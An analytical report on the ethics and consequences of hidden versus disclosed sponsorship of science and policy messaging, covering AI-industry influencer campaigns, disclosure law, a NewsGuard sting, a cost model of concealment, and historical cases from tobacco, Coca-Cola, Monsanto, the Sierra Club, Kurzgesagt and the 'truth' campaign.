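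Figures from Pfau and colleagues suggest that exposing a front group only partly reverses its influence on people who haven't been warned, although the researchers conclude that exposure cancels the influence completely. A week before the press release, 116 of the students read a warning headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead" from "Citizens for Corporate Responsibility", a group the researchers had made up. The other 88 read an unrelated opinion column. Among these unwarned students, support for government action fell from 5.51 to 5.13 and recovered only to 5.27 after exposure, which undid little more than a third of the drop. Among the warned students, support fell from 5.62 to 5.45 and then rose to 5.70. Most real audiences resemble the unwarned students. The estimate for that group is imprecise because it had only 88 students, but a cynical sponsor could reasonably hope to keep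 part of what the campaign had won after being caught.

The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from hiding the sponsor and how much came from the sponsor being Exxon-Mobil, because no students read the same press release with the company's name on it. Besley's experiments found that a food company made research seem less fair even when its involvement was public. The three groups had also chosen names that suggested the opposite of what they wanted, which is a much worse deception than leaving a sponsor's name off a video whose message the sponsor believes. And the students had to read the exposure, while many people who see a real campaign never hear that a journalist exposed it.

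Later research hasn't settled much. Boman (2023), writing about fake grassroots attacks on organisations, still refers to initial evidence that revealing a campaign's intent makes it less persuasive, and cites Pfau's experiment. Studies of warning people beforehand have produced conflicting results. Boman reports that Miller and colleagues had some success with such warnings in 2013, but *Building Resistance to Front Group Stealth* reports that a 2010 experiment by Robertson and colleagues did not find the protection that Pfau had found.

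### Hidden money from the AI industry

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* on an influencer campaign by Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the industry's super PAC network Leading the Future. She had an unusual source, because the campaign had offered her money too. Obsolete, a newsletter very critical of the network, quotes her account. Marketing agencies were pitching deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. An employee of one agency, SM4, told her that the aim was to shift public debate subtly. (Huxiu described the script as an attack on safety rules, but the pitch that Lorenz reported was about China.)

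IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which retells the *Wired* article, reports that creators at first posted about family routines or personal productivity while praising American AI. Some of these posts were labelled as advertising but did not make clear who was paying. Later, the agencies asked for more direct warnings about China and suggested scripts that creators could deliver while cooking or looking after children. Some creators declined because they did not want to make lifestyle videos political.

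*The Influence Machine* also reports that the campaign picked women whose lifestyle and family content had left-leaning audiences, and that a Republican operative answered when Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment. The sponsor's missing name therefore matters more than it would on most advertisements, because these viewers would probably have doubted that a group funded by Silicon Valley investors shared their goals.

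Obsolete also reports that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. The reply may be true, but working through layers of contractors also lets a sponsor blame one of them when a campaign is exposed.

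Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X that seemed to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", while the other, "John Doomer", posed as a frightened opponent of AI and shared violent images, including one of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, the "John Doomer" account damaged the reputation of people who warn about AI by impersonating one of them. Neither a sponsorship label nor a list of donors would have protected viewers, who had no reason to doubt that "John Doomer" was an angry man.

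In November 2026, Model Republic published the largest investigation. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, so it has a side in this dispute, but it published the data for others to check. It found at least two dozen campaigns on AI topics in which more than 80 accounts on X shared links to particular articles. Most of the articles attacked AI companies as "woke", supported selling Nvidia's chips to China, or opposed regulation. All the campaigns seem to have run through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm that declined to comment.

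Philip Dowdell, who wrote the article, traced the campaigns by following the shortened links that creators posted. These links usually sent the browser briefly through an intermediate site, mycreator.studio, with a code for the creator and the campaign, before opening the destination page. Many of the final addresses contained the tag "urban_legend", including any that named another traffic source. In an archived copy of its terms from December 2023, Urban Legend promises creators a fee for each tracked click, sign-up or similar action.

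This is good evidence that the posts used Urban Legend's tracking system. Model Republic says only that the influencers were "likely" paid, because it has the firm's general terms but no receipt for each post. It is similarly careful about the articles, several of which also show signs of having been paid for. It is even less certain who the clients were. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with ties to David Sacks. Several served Nvidia's interests, but that does not show that Nvidia paid for them.

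An earlier Model Republic article, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), rests on weaker evidence. It pointed to suspicious similarities between posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Similar wording suggests coordination, but political allies also share talking points without being paid. The links in the later investigation are more convincing because they contained tracking codes, which are only useful if someone is counting clicks.

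### Hidden money on the safety side

The Philadelphia Inquirer described ControlAI's sponsored videos, the Future of Life Institute's grants and the Frame Fellowship in some detail, but did not mention any sponsor asking a creator to conceal a payment. The institute's grant terms require creators to disclose its funding. This is a real difference from Build American AI, but it does not prove that AI safety organisations have never hidden payments, and such payments are hard to find. The watchdog that has looked hardest for them is worried about the AI industry, and an equally persistent critic of AI safety organisations might find some.

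Three of the articles in the Urban Legend campaigns took a cautionary or pro-safety line, so somebody may have bought hidden promotion for that side too. But an article's slant doesn't identify its funder, either here or in the Nvidia case. It is also unknown which client was behind the script that Sabine Hossenfelder refused, and whether the paid creators in Huxiu's account of "Protect What's Human" name the Future of Life Institute.

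Vague wording, as in the description of MinuteEarth's video, is the better-documented problem. MinuteEarth's viewers at least have ControlAI's name to look up, unlike the audience for an "ad" that names no sponsor.

### What the rules require

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, expects influencers to be clear about commercial partnerships. Someone paid to promote toothpaste, for example, should add "#ad" or something equally plain. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley (2026) explain in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* that this guidance does not apply to political partnerships. The Federal Election Commission, which makes campaigns put their names on ordinary advertisements, usually does not require disclosure from influencers either.

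Companies selling a product such as juice have to disclose more about paid posts than groups trying to change the law. Four states have rules on paid political posts, but only for state and local races. California is one of them. Its regulator investigated posts by influencers who did not disclose that Steyer's campaign had paid them, but closed the case without fines.

A sponsored warning about superintelligence fits none of these categories well. A video that asks viewers to write to lawmakers is closer to political speech than to product advertising, so the FTC's commercial rule probably does not cover it. CeSIA, a French nonprofit, went beyond what American rules required of it when it treated free advice as a "material connection". The Build American AI posts are harder to classify, because a woman explaining how AI helps her through the day sounds like someone endorsing a product.

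Congress may narrow the disclosure gap a little. In June 2026 Representative Mark Takano introduced a bill that would make influencers disclose payments from candidates and political committees. According to The New York Times, the bill would not cover a nonprofit that pays for videos about an issue but backs no candidate.

TikTok goes further than the law and bans all paid political content, including posts that creators are paid to make. The ban discourages disclosure, because creators who label such posts run a greater risk of having them removed than creators who say nothing. Sander Jennings, whom Katie Porter's campaign for governor paid $22,000, said they agreed to put the disclosure in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. The New York Times found seven disclosures for Porter in a part of the comments that TikTok hides as potentially offensive, where few people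 would look.

The Mozilla Foundation had already found influencers with clear paid relationships to political groups posting on TikTok despite the ban. How the ban applies to AI safety is uncertain. A paid video urging viewers to support a law against superintelligence would probably break it, but a Frame fellow's video about automation at work probably would not. Many topics fall between these two, and a creator who is unsure whether the ban covers a video has a reason to leave the label off.

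Even where disclosure is required, enforcement is weak. Indicator investigated firms that mass-produce product videos made to look spontaneous and found that the FTC and the platforms mostly did not intervene. After Indicator asked TikTok and the firms about the campaigns, most or all of the content disappeared from several accounts, so its questions seem to have had more effect than the regulator.

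### Creators who would take the money

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how readily American political influencers would hide a payment. It emailed 60 of them, posing as an invented consultancy called R&H Strategies. According to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026), the emails offered between $750 and $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate whose politics matched the influencer's. The emails said the video should feel "organic" and asked the influencers not to disclose the payment.

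NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports in its headline that 35% of influencers "agree" to these terms, which slightly overstates the result. Twenty-one of the 60 expressed interest and did not object to the condition, according to the NewsGuard passage quoted in Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026). In nine of NewsGuard's 12 follow-up telephone interviews, the influencer or a representative confirmed that they would hide the payment. One talent manager later denied that this amounted to accepting a deal. Nobody made a video or received any money.

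Therefore, 15% of the people NewsGuard approached firmly agreed. Most of the others apparently never answered, which doesn't mean they refused on principle. Only five declined, and two questioned the condition. Among those who responded, the interested outnumbered everyone else by three to one. Creators with between 50,000 and 150,000 followers were the keenest, perhaps because their audiences are large enough to interest sponsors but don't yet earn them much income.

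The test involved political influencers in the last weeks before an election, so its figures may not apply to science channels. A chemistry presenter with a long record has more to lose than someone who endorses candidates for a living. The test still suggests that a sponsor who wanted to hide payments could easily find creators to help, and that disclosure depends heavily on whether the sponsor insists on it.

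Heather Overstreet, a conservative influencer in Missouri, was one of the two who raised questions. She asked the callers whether they knew they were "technically not allowed to do that" and cited her state's disclosure rules. She later posted a recording of the conversation on TikTok, which would have caused a scandal for a real consultancy even though it never hired her.

### When hiding pays

A simple calculation shows what a sponsor is gambling on. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that labelling a video costs 5 units of persuasion. Hiding the payment costs nothing unless somebody exposes it, in which case the sponsor loses 60. If the chance of exposure is p, hiding costs 60p on average, so it pays when

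60p < 5, or p < 5/60 ≈ 8.3%

A sponsor who thinks each creator has a 2% chance of exposure expects to lose 1.2 units on a hidden payment and 5 on a labelled one. Taking the videos one at a time, she would hide every payment. But if she hires 30 creators and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one payment comes out is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

Whether this should change her mind depends on how far the damage spreads. If each exposure hurts only the video concerned, hiding 30 payments loses 36 units on average, far less than the 150 lost by labelling them. If one exposure discredits the whole campaign, every video has a 45% chance of losing 60 units, an average loss of about 27 each, compared with 5 for a labelled video. On that assumption, hiding becomes the worse choice once there are five creators. Between these extremes, the two policies do equal damage across 30 videos when the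 first exposure loses each of the other videos about 9 units, roughly a seventh of the direct damage.

The result depends heavily on the 12-to-1 ratio between the damage from exposure and the damage from disclosure, and the experiments suggest a smaller ratio. Pfau's front groups lost 0.97 points of credibility, or about 0.86 standard deviations, when the news story exposed them. The average loss from a label in Eisend's pooled studies is about 0.26 standard deviations. On these figures, exposure would do about three times as much damage as disclosure, and a sponsor would do better by hiding until the chance of exposure reached about 30%. The comparison is crude, since one figure comes from students reading about oil and drug companies and the other mostly from brand advertising. It also covers only the immediate reaction, whereas a creator may lose viewers for years. Still, there is some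 evidence for a sponsor's belief that exposure is not catastrophic, and a sponsor who holds it would not be worried by a 2% risk with a single creator.

Her estimate of the risk is probably too low, because people who turn the money down can also reveal the offer. Lorenz, Overstreet and Hossenfelder all made an offer public without accepting it. If 35% of creators say yes, a sponsor has to approach about 86 to hire 30. If each of the 86 has a 2% chance of going public, the chance that at least one does is about 82%. In the NewsGuard test, one person in 60 published a recording, which is close to the assumed 2%, though she may have known by then that the offer was a test.

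One discovery can also expose many accounts at once. Model Republic identified more than 80 through a single tracking system. If a shared system were the only weak point and had a 2% chance of discovery, the chance of any exposure would be 2% instead of 45%, but discovery would reveal the whole campaign. Real campaigns have both shared and separate weak points. The tracking links existed because Urban Legend pays by results, which a sponsor cannot measure without leaving evidence.

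### Losses that fall on other people

Spillover is the loss of trust that spreads from one exposed communicator to others who make the same case. The sponsor has little reason to count it. Suppose the first exposure makes each of her other videos lose 5 units. By hiding, she then loses about 101 units on average, still less than the 150 she would lose by labelling. If the same scandal makes other organisations lose a total of 200 units, the average total loss rises to about 192. Hiding is then worse than labelling for the cause as a whole, even though it is better for the sponsor. Groups that disclosed every payment would bear part of the loss without having had any say in the decision.

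Linzer and colleagues report that commenters now regularly accuse unpaid political influencers of being paid. Warnings about AI attract the same suspicion. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a message that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, he added "This is not a marketing stunt", and Obsolete reports that conspiracy theories followed anyway. Those theories spread without any exposed payment, and one real case would make them much harder to dismiss.

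AI safety organisations are especially vulnerable to exposure because their opponents have already prepared the public to suspect hidden funding. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported David Sacks's charge that a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" is behind the public's hostility to AI. The charge works rather like the warning Pfau gave to some of the students, whose opinions swung back furthest once they learned who was behind the press release. If one small safety group were caught hiding a payment, it would look like proof of Sacks's whole story, although it would not show where most people's opinions come from.

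The industry's hidden campaigns also have spillover. OpenAI says it has given no money to Leading the Future or Build American AI, whose best-known backer is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, acting in a personal capacity. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If congressional staff don't distinguish a company from a group its president funds, casual viewers are unlikely to distinguish ControlAI from the Future of Life Institute.

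Disclosing every payment would not end the suspicion. In a July 2026 survey by the Rainey Center, which Linzer and colleagues cite, 48% of respondents said that campaigns should not be allowed to pay creators to promote candidates even if they disclose it. People may be more tolerant of payment for a cause than for a candidate, but an organisation that always discloses should still expect some viewers to object to creators being paid.

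The calculation also counts disclosure only as a drawback, although some audiences take it as a sign of honesty. It leaves out the creator, who may be risking years of goodwill for a $2,000 fee. It also leaves out timing. Exposure often comes months after the video, so a sponsor who cares only about the next few months can largely ignore it. Election campaigns are in that position, and so, in a way, are people who believe that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that persuading people now matters more than being trusted later. That belief is common among people who fund warnings about AI, and it makes concealment more tempting to them than to a juice company that expects to be in business in 2050.

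The sum also leaves out any loss to the viewers whom a hidden payment misleads. They would have wanted to know who was paying, and the sponsor hid it because they might have used the information. Hiding it wrongs them even if nobody finds out.

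## Past cases of funded science messaging

Most experiments on sponsorship last a few minutes, and even Pfau's study of front groups ended after four weeks. Disputes over real campaigns can last decades. Six of them show how people react when they learn, or already know, who paid. Tobacco companies and Coca-Cola paid for science that helped them resist regulation. A plant scientist, an environmental group and a YouTube channel had good support for their claims but still got into trouble over their funding. The "truth" anti-smoking campaign was openly funded with tobacco money, and researchers measured its results.

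### The tobacco companies' research committee

On 4 January 1954, American cigarette makers responded to reports linking smoking to lung cancer by running a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", reproduced in *TIRC Announced*, reached an estimated 43 million people. The companies said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that they believed their products did no harm. They also promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct the work, and scientists with no interest in the cigarette business would advise.

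The advertisement named the 14 companies and trade associations behind it, which is more disclosure than most sponsored videos give today, but readers couldn't see who ran the committee. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran it for the companies from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

The tobacco companies chose the scientific advisers and picked nobody known to think that cigarettes caused disease. Much of the research they paid for had little to do with that question. In a 1989 survey of the funded scientists, only one in six said their work concerned the relationship between smoking and health.

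Meanwhile, the tobacco companies' own scientists were reaching conclusions that the public did not hear. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1970 Philip Morris's director of research stated the purpose of the research programme: "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation".

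Outsiders learned most of this from lawsuits and whistleblowers. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research on the industry's internal documents to 1995, 41 years after the advertisement. A 1998 settlement with American states required the companies to dissolve the committee, which they had renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. A court later banned them from setting up anything similar, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

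*Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* says the documents severely hurt the industry's credibility. This is surely right, although it is the judgement of public health researchers, not a survey result. A sponsorship label could not have prevented the damage, since the advertisement already had one. The companies lost credibility when people could compare what the companies said publicly with what their own scientists had told them.

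### Coca-Cola and energy balance

In August 2015 The New York Times reported that Coca-Cola had spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network. Its scientists explained obesity as an imbalance between the calories people eat and burn, which implied that people could keep drinking cola if they exercised enough. One leading member said there was "virtually no compelling evidence" for blaming obesity on fast food or sugary drinks, although a great deal of research links both to weight gain.

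The company's intentions became clearer in 2016, when the consumer group US Right to Know used a state freedom of information law to obtain Coca-Cola's proposal for the network. Rhona Applebaum, then Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, had emailed it to a small group of academics in July 2014. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) analyses the document. Co-author Gary Ruskin works for US Right to Know, so the paper is not a neutral source, but the most damaging phrases in it are quoted from Coca-Cola.

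Coca-Cola wanted the network to be a "weapon" in a "growing war between the public health community and private industry" while looking like an "honest broker". Applebaum told two of the academics that the company had to be "hands-off" once the network was running. Coca-Cola planned to have the network train journalists and bloggers, nominate its scholars for government panels, and operate in a way "akin to a political campaign".

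Barlow and colleagues accept that many of these aims might have been reasonable for a truly independent group. Exercise does affect weight, and scientists who think the public neglects it can reasonably hold workshops for journalists. Coca-Cola could find academics who already emphasised exercise and help them get much more attention, without having to dictate their conclusions.

Coca-Cola had also used money to influence which topics scientists discussed. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* describes a $100,000 donation that gave the company two panels at a 2012 conference on physical activity and public health. Applebaum wrote that the company had no part in designing them "other than suggesting a topic area". The topics were sedentary behaviour and the future of physical activity policy, so speakers could leave out sugar without being told to. The recorded donor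 was the Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness, which Coca-Cola had set up and Applebaum headed.

After the exposure, Coca-Cola published "transparency lists" of the experts it had funded in six countries. *The physical activity and nutrition-related corporate social responsibility initiatives* cites a finding by Serôdio and two co-authors that the American list left out 471 authors of 128 studies. *Coca-Cola*, an analysis of the company's research funding, identifies a former president of the American College of Sports Medicine as the most prolific funded author. He had received about $5.4 million to study energy balance and played a pivotal role in creating the network. Researchers have checked Coca-Cola's disclosures in some detail, but apparently nobody measured how much trust the company or the scientists lost.

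### Monsanto and Kevin Folta

Kevin Folta, a plant scientist at the University of Florida, explained genetically modified crops to the public and argued with their opponents. Most scientists agree with him that the approved crops are as safe to eat as conventional ones. In August 2014 Monsanto, which sold such crops, gave $25,000 to support his work.

Folta sent Monsanto a nine-page proposal for solving what he called the "biotech communications problem". Monsanto gave him a grant to use at his discretion for his "research and outreach projects", according to the grant letter quoted by U.S. Right to Know, the group that later obtained Coca-Cola's proposal.

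Monsanto had reason to pay for a professor at a public university to make the case, because audiences would believe him more readily than they would believe the company. Fortune (2015), summarising a New York Times investigation, quotes an email in which Michael Lohuis, a director at Monsanto, proposed the grant and called it "a great 3rd-party approach".

The grant's terms let Folta decide what to say, and the sum was small. The NESS (2015), a sceptics' site that defends him, lists travel expenses and snacks among the uses of the money and repeats his description of it as "gas money and sandwiches". The trade publication Feedstuffs (2015) reported that the money supported workshops that taught scientists to talk to the public about biotechnology. However, the Associated Press reported that his emails also showed a close relationship with Monsanto, DuPont and their public relations firm,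 Ketchum.

Folta's description of himself did him more harm than the sandwiches. Organic-Market.info, a site for the organic food trade, reports that he repeatedly called himself an "independent scientist" while Monsanto, Ketchum and an industry association reimbursed his travel. In November 2014, three months after the grant, he and a correspondent discussed a short biography to introduce his open letter. Emails published by U.S. Right to Know show that he asked to change the last sentence because Monsanto indirectly sponsored some outreach events. "Let's just keep it 100% clean," he wrote. His correspondent preferred a more definite statement that Folta's research "receives no funding from Monsanto or any other biotech companies".

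Folta was evidently trying to avoid making a false statement. The sentence about his research was true if he spent all the grant on outreach. But the open letter about biotechnology was itself outreach, so its readers would want to know about the outreach money.

*Nature* reported Monsanto's grant to Kevin Folta in August 2015. Writing for a site that opposes genetically modified crops, Robinson and Matthews (2015) called it a damaging conflict of interest "despite claims of no Monsanto funding" in *Kevin Folta received $25,000 from Monsanto*. According to Clayton's *Activists Targeting Ag Professors Through Open-Record Requests*, Folta said that he had released the information voluntarily and that the funding had always been on his record. A grant can be in a university's records without the public hearing about it, so his defence doesn't answer the complaint that audiences did not know.

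On 27 August, after threats against Folta, the university announced that it would give the $25,000 to the campus food pantry. Folta had hoped that giving up the money would quiet his opponents, but the attacks and calls for his dismissal continued, according to a University of Waikato blog post. In September he conceded that there were "many things I could have done differently".

### The Sierra Club's gas money

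The Sierra Club, the largest environmental advocacy group in the United States, ran a campaign called Beyond Coal to close coal-fired power stations. Between 2007 and 2010 it accepted more than $25 million for the campaign from the gas industry ($26 million by the Club's own count), mostly from Aubrey McClendon, chief executive of the gas driller Chesapeake Energy. *Time* magazine first reported the donations on 2 February 2012, and the Society of Environmental Journalists (2012) reprinted the opening of the article.

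Power companies that give up coal often burn gas instead, so McClendon stood to profit from the campaign. The case against coal was strong without his money, but the donations raised more doubt about what the Club said, or failed to say, about gas. Many members wanted the Club to oppose fracking, in which drillers force fluid into rock at high pressure to release gas.

Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), an article from its New York members, describes their attempts to persuade the national leadership. They found that most board members knew little about fracking, and those who knew more kept repeating "We need natural gas as a bridge fuel". The Club was holding back on an issue that already affected more than 30 states, so the New Yorkers began to suspect that something was wrong.

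Michael Brune, who became executive director in 2010, stopped the donations and turned down another $30 million. GlobalPost (2012) reported him as saying that the Club's earlier leaders had accepted the money because they believed gas was a safer and cleaner alternative to coal. If so, McClendon's money did not cause their support for gas, but it may have made them slower to reconsider it. That effect is harder to rule out, even for the leaders themselves.

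The Club had ended the relationship two years before the story appeared, but it made things worse in the final week. The newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter had heard about the donations from an insider and asked the Club about them. Its article *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don’t Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012) reproduces Brune's reply to two West Virginia members who had asked the same question. Brune wrote, "We do not and will not take any money" from gas companies, and named Chesapeake. On Tuesday of the final week, a spokesperson sent the newsletter a similar sentence. The newsletter then asked whether the Club had taken such money in the past. The spokesperson didn't respond until Thursday night, when they offered an interview and pointed out that *Time* had just published its article.

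Brune's statement was true of the present and future, but to members who had asked about the past, it looked like an attempt to mislead them. The newsletter's headline was about the denial as much as the money. *Not so strange bedfellows* (Adams, 2012) reports that some longtime members felt betrayed, though it appeared on a nuclear industry site with its own interest in the dispute.

The coal industry also made good use of the story. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Clean Energy Gets Dirty*, a spokesman for the National Mining Association said that gas companies had needed to get coal out of the way and asked, "What better hit man than the Sierra Club?" The story let him talk about McClendon instead of having to defend coal.

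In 2011 Bloomberg Philanthropies committed $50 million over four years to Beyond Coal, about twice as much as the campaign had received in gas money. Michael Bloomberg and Brune announced the gift outside a coal-fired plant in Virginia, and it did not cause a comparable scandal. Openness probably helped, but Bloomberg also did not run a gas company, so the comparison cannot show how much.

### Kurzgesagt and the foundations

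Kurzgesagt is an animation studio in Munich whose main YouTube channel explains science to more than 25 million subscribers. The Gates Foundation's public grants database lists a grant to the studio of $570,000 over 49 months (*Kurzgesagt*, 2015). The foundation's policy and advocacy division made the grant "to advocate and communicate" for more funding of global health research.

Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of AI safety, later paid far more. Its *Kurzgesagt* entry on the first contract, from December 2021, lists about $2.65 million over two years to make and translate videos. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* (2022) lists about $2.98 million more for short videos on platforms such as TikTok. Some of the videos would cover humanity's long-run future and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

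In December 2022 a YouTuber called The Hated One accused Kurzgesagt of being "a major tool for propaganda" for billionaires. According to the video's summary, billionaires' funds had given the channel an estimated $7 million, twice what its supporters had paid through the crowdfunding site Patreon. The three published payments come to $6.2 million, so the estimate was roughly right. The funding information was already public, and the sources listed under the video include the two foundations' own records and an article by Kurzgesagt about its sponsorships.

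Kurzgesagt responded in January 2023 that 65% of its income from 2020 to 2022 had come from viewers and 24% from sponsorships and grants. Both sides chose comparisons that favored their own case. The Hated One compared the foundations' money with Patreon income alone and left out the shop, where viewers also spend a lot. Kurzgesagt counted YouTube advertising revenue as money from viewers, which is a generous definition. Its figures still give a better idea of how much it depends on foundations, because they cover all its income.

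The channel also said that sponsors and donors had no editorial influence, and that every deal it signed included this condition. That can be true even though the Gates Foundation's stated purpose seems to contradict it, because a foundation that wants more money for global health can choose a studio that already cares about the subject and then not interfere. Kurzgesagt's page for sponsors, *Let's create together!*, invites people who want to "raise awareness for a certain topic" and says the studio loves to work with "like-minded people". Sponsors can therefore influence which videos get made even if they cannot change the scripts.

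Some critics were not satisfied. Daily Tidings' *How the Gates Foundation and Kurzgesagt Provide Propaganda for a Curious Internet* called the channel "a literal propaganda machine". The accusation clearly did not ruin Kurzgesagt, which kept taking such money and in 2025 accepted another Gates Foundation grant, announced on the same page for sponsors. It is unknown whether viewers now trust its videos on global health or the long-run future a little less, since people who lose some trust in a channel rarely unsubscribe.

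### The "truth" advertisements

The "truth" anti-smoking campaign came out of the 1998 settlement between the largest American cigarette makers and 46 states. Part of the money went to a new nonprofit, now called Truth Initiative, for advertisements to keep 12- to 17-year-olds from smoking. The tobacco companies paid for advertising against their own product, but the nonprofit ran the campaign. The settlement was public, so the campaign had no hidden sponsor.

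Among Americans aged 12 to 17, 23% smoked when the "truth" campaign began and 9% did in 2013. Cigarette prices and smoking rules also changed over that period, so the drop does not measure the campaign's effect. *Cost and Threshold Analysis of the FinishIt Campaign to Prevent Youth Smoking* cites an estimate that "truth" kept more than 450,000 young people from smoking over four years.

*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* followed the same young people over time and compared "truth" with "Think. Don't Smoke", an advertising campaign by the tobacco company Philip Morris. Those who had seen "truth" were more likely to hold anti-smoking beliefs later, whether or not they had been at high risk of smoking. The Philip Morris campaign seemed to work only on those at low risk.

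Of the six cases, this one comes closest to testing the effect of the sponsor, since both campaigns told teenagers not to smoke. But the advertisements also differed, and teenagers may have ignored the company's because they were dull. Young people who remember an advertisement may also differ in other ways from those who don't. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* also notes that tobacco companies used such youth programmes to fight regulation.

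Two other studies are less favorable to "truth". One of them, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no link between the advertising 18-year-olds had seen and whether they started smoking in the next year or two. It concludes that any effect may have been short-lived. But 18-year-olds were older than the campaign's intended audience, so the result doesn't contradict the estimate of 450,000.

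*Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) examined an earlier "truth" campaign in Florida using telephone surveys, each of about 1,800 young people. Smoking fell while the campaign ran from 1998 to 2001 and was still falling in 2004. By 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 or over. This is consistent with the advertisements having worked and then worn off, but something else may have changed in Florida over those years.

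Overall, the evidence suggests that the "truth" campaign changed what teenagers believed and probably prevented some smoking while it ran. It doesn't show whether teenagers trusted the sponsor, because researchers asked them about cigarettes.

### How the funding came out

| Case | Did the audience know who paid? | Who controlled the message? | What brought out the rest? | What did researchers measure? |
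|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco research committee, 1954 | Yes | The companies and their PR firm | Lawsuits and whistleblowers | What the companies knew |
| Global Energy Balance Network | Coca-Cola tried to hide its role | Coca-Cola and sympathetic academics | A newspaper, then a records request | Gaps in Coca-Cola's lists |
| Kevin Folta | Mostly not until August 2015 | Folta, under the grant's terms | *Nature* and a records request | Apparently nothing |
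| Sierra Club | No | The Sierra Club | An insider's tip and *Time* | Apparently nothing |
| Kurzgesagt | Only if they looked it up | Kurzgesagt, by its own account | A critic who read public records | Apparently nothing |
| "truth" | Yes | The nonprofit | There was no secret | Beliefs and smoking |

Audiences hardly ever worked out from a message who had funded it. The Sierra Club's New York members came closest, by noticing what the club wasn't saying. In the other cases, people learned of the funding from records or from someone with access to them.

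Two of the disputes depended on American public records laws, which let anyone request the emails of professors at state universities. Coca-Cola and Monsanto wanted academics because the public trusts them, but those academics' correspondence was much easier to obtain than the companies' own. YouTubers and private nonprofits do not have to answer such requests, but a state university professor who checks a script for one of them does, and the request would also cover the sponsor's emails to her.

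Foundations' grant databases are easier still to search, but they have gaps. Open Philanthropy's page about the short videos says it typically does not publish pages for contractor agreements and made an exception here. Payments to creators are quite likely to be made under such agreements. The Hated One could find this payment only because Open Philanthropy had chosen to publish it.

The size of a payment was a poor predictor of how much trouble it caused. Monsanto gave Folta about a thousandth of what the gas industry gave the Sierra Club, yet he received threats. Critics focused less on the amount than on who had paid and whether the recipient had been honest about it. Opponents will therefore disregard a fee's small size if a sponsor uses it as a reason not to disclose the payment.

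### Answers that made matters worse

The most damaging answers were technically true. Brune's answer covered the present and the future when people had asked about the past, and the sentence about Folta covered research when the payment was for outreach. Such an answer does the speaker little harm until the facts come out. Critics can then cite the careful wording as proof that the speaker knew what people wanted to find out.

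Incomplete disclosure has a similar drawback. Researchers checked Coca-Cola's transparency lists and reported that names were missing. The company may simply have kept poor records, but omissions look deliberate when a company presents its list as transparent.

Folta and the Sierra Club both gave up the money, but too late for it to help them much. Folta's opponents treated this as a confession, or at least kept criticizing him. The Sierra Club had stopped the donations voluntarily in 2010, and if it had announced this at the time, the story might have been about a new director who refused $30 million from a gas company. Two years later, *Time* mentioned the refusal only as a detail in a story about the money the Club had taken.

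Kurzgesagt's response withstood criticism better. It gave figures and a general rule about its contracts, and critics could already find the main payments in public databases. In 2019 the channel had admitted that it had not always asked experts to check its scripts, and had removed two old videos, which may have made viewers more willing to believe it. But the accusation concerned information that was already public, which is much easier to explain than something kept secret.

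All of this evidence is about what critics and journalists wrote. A denial that annoys a newsletter editor may not bother the public, and most people who heard about the Sierra Club's gas money probably never heard about Brune's email.

### The campaigns nobody remembers

Except for "truth", these cases are famous because something went wrong. Journalists don't write exposés about scientists who took $25,000 from a company, said so at the start of each talk, and met no objection. Scientists who took the money, said nothing, and were never caught can't be counted either. The five disputes could have come from ten paid campaigns or ten thousand, so they don't show how often such campaigns go wrong.

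The missing cases make hidden funding look riskier than it is, because no one reports on funding that stays hidden. They also make funding in general look more harmful than it is. For example, Kurzgesagt lists six other partners besides the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, including the European Union and the Red Cross, but The Hated One's complaint was about the billionaires.

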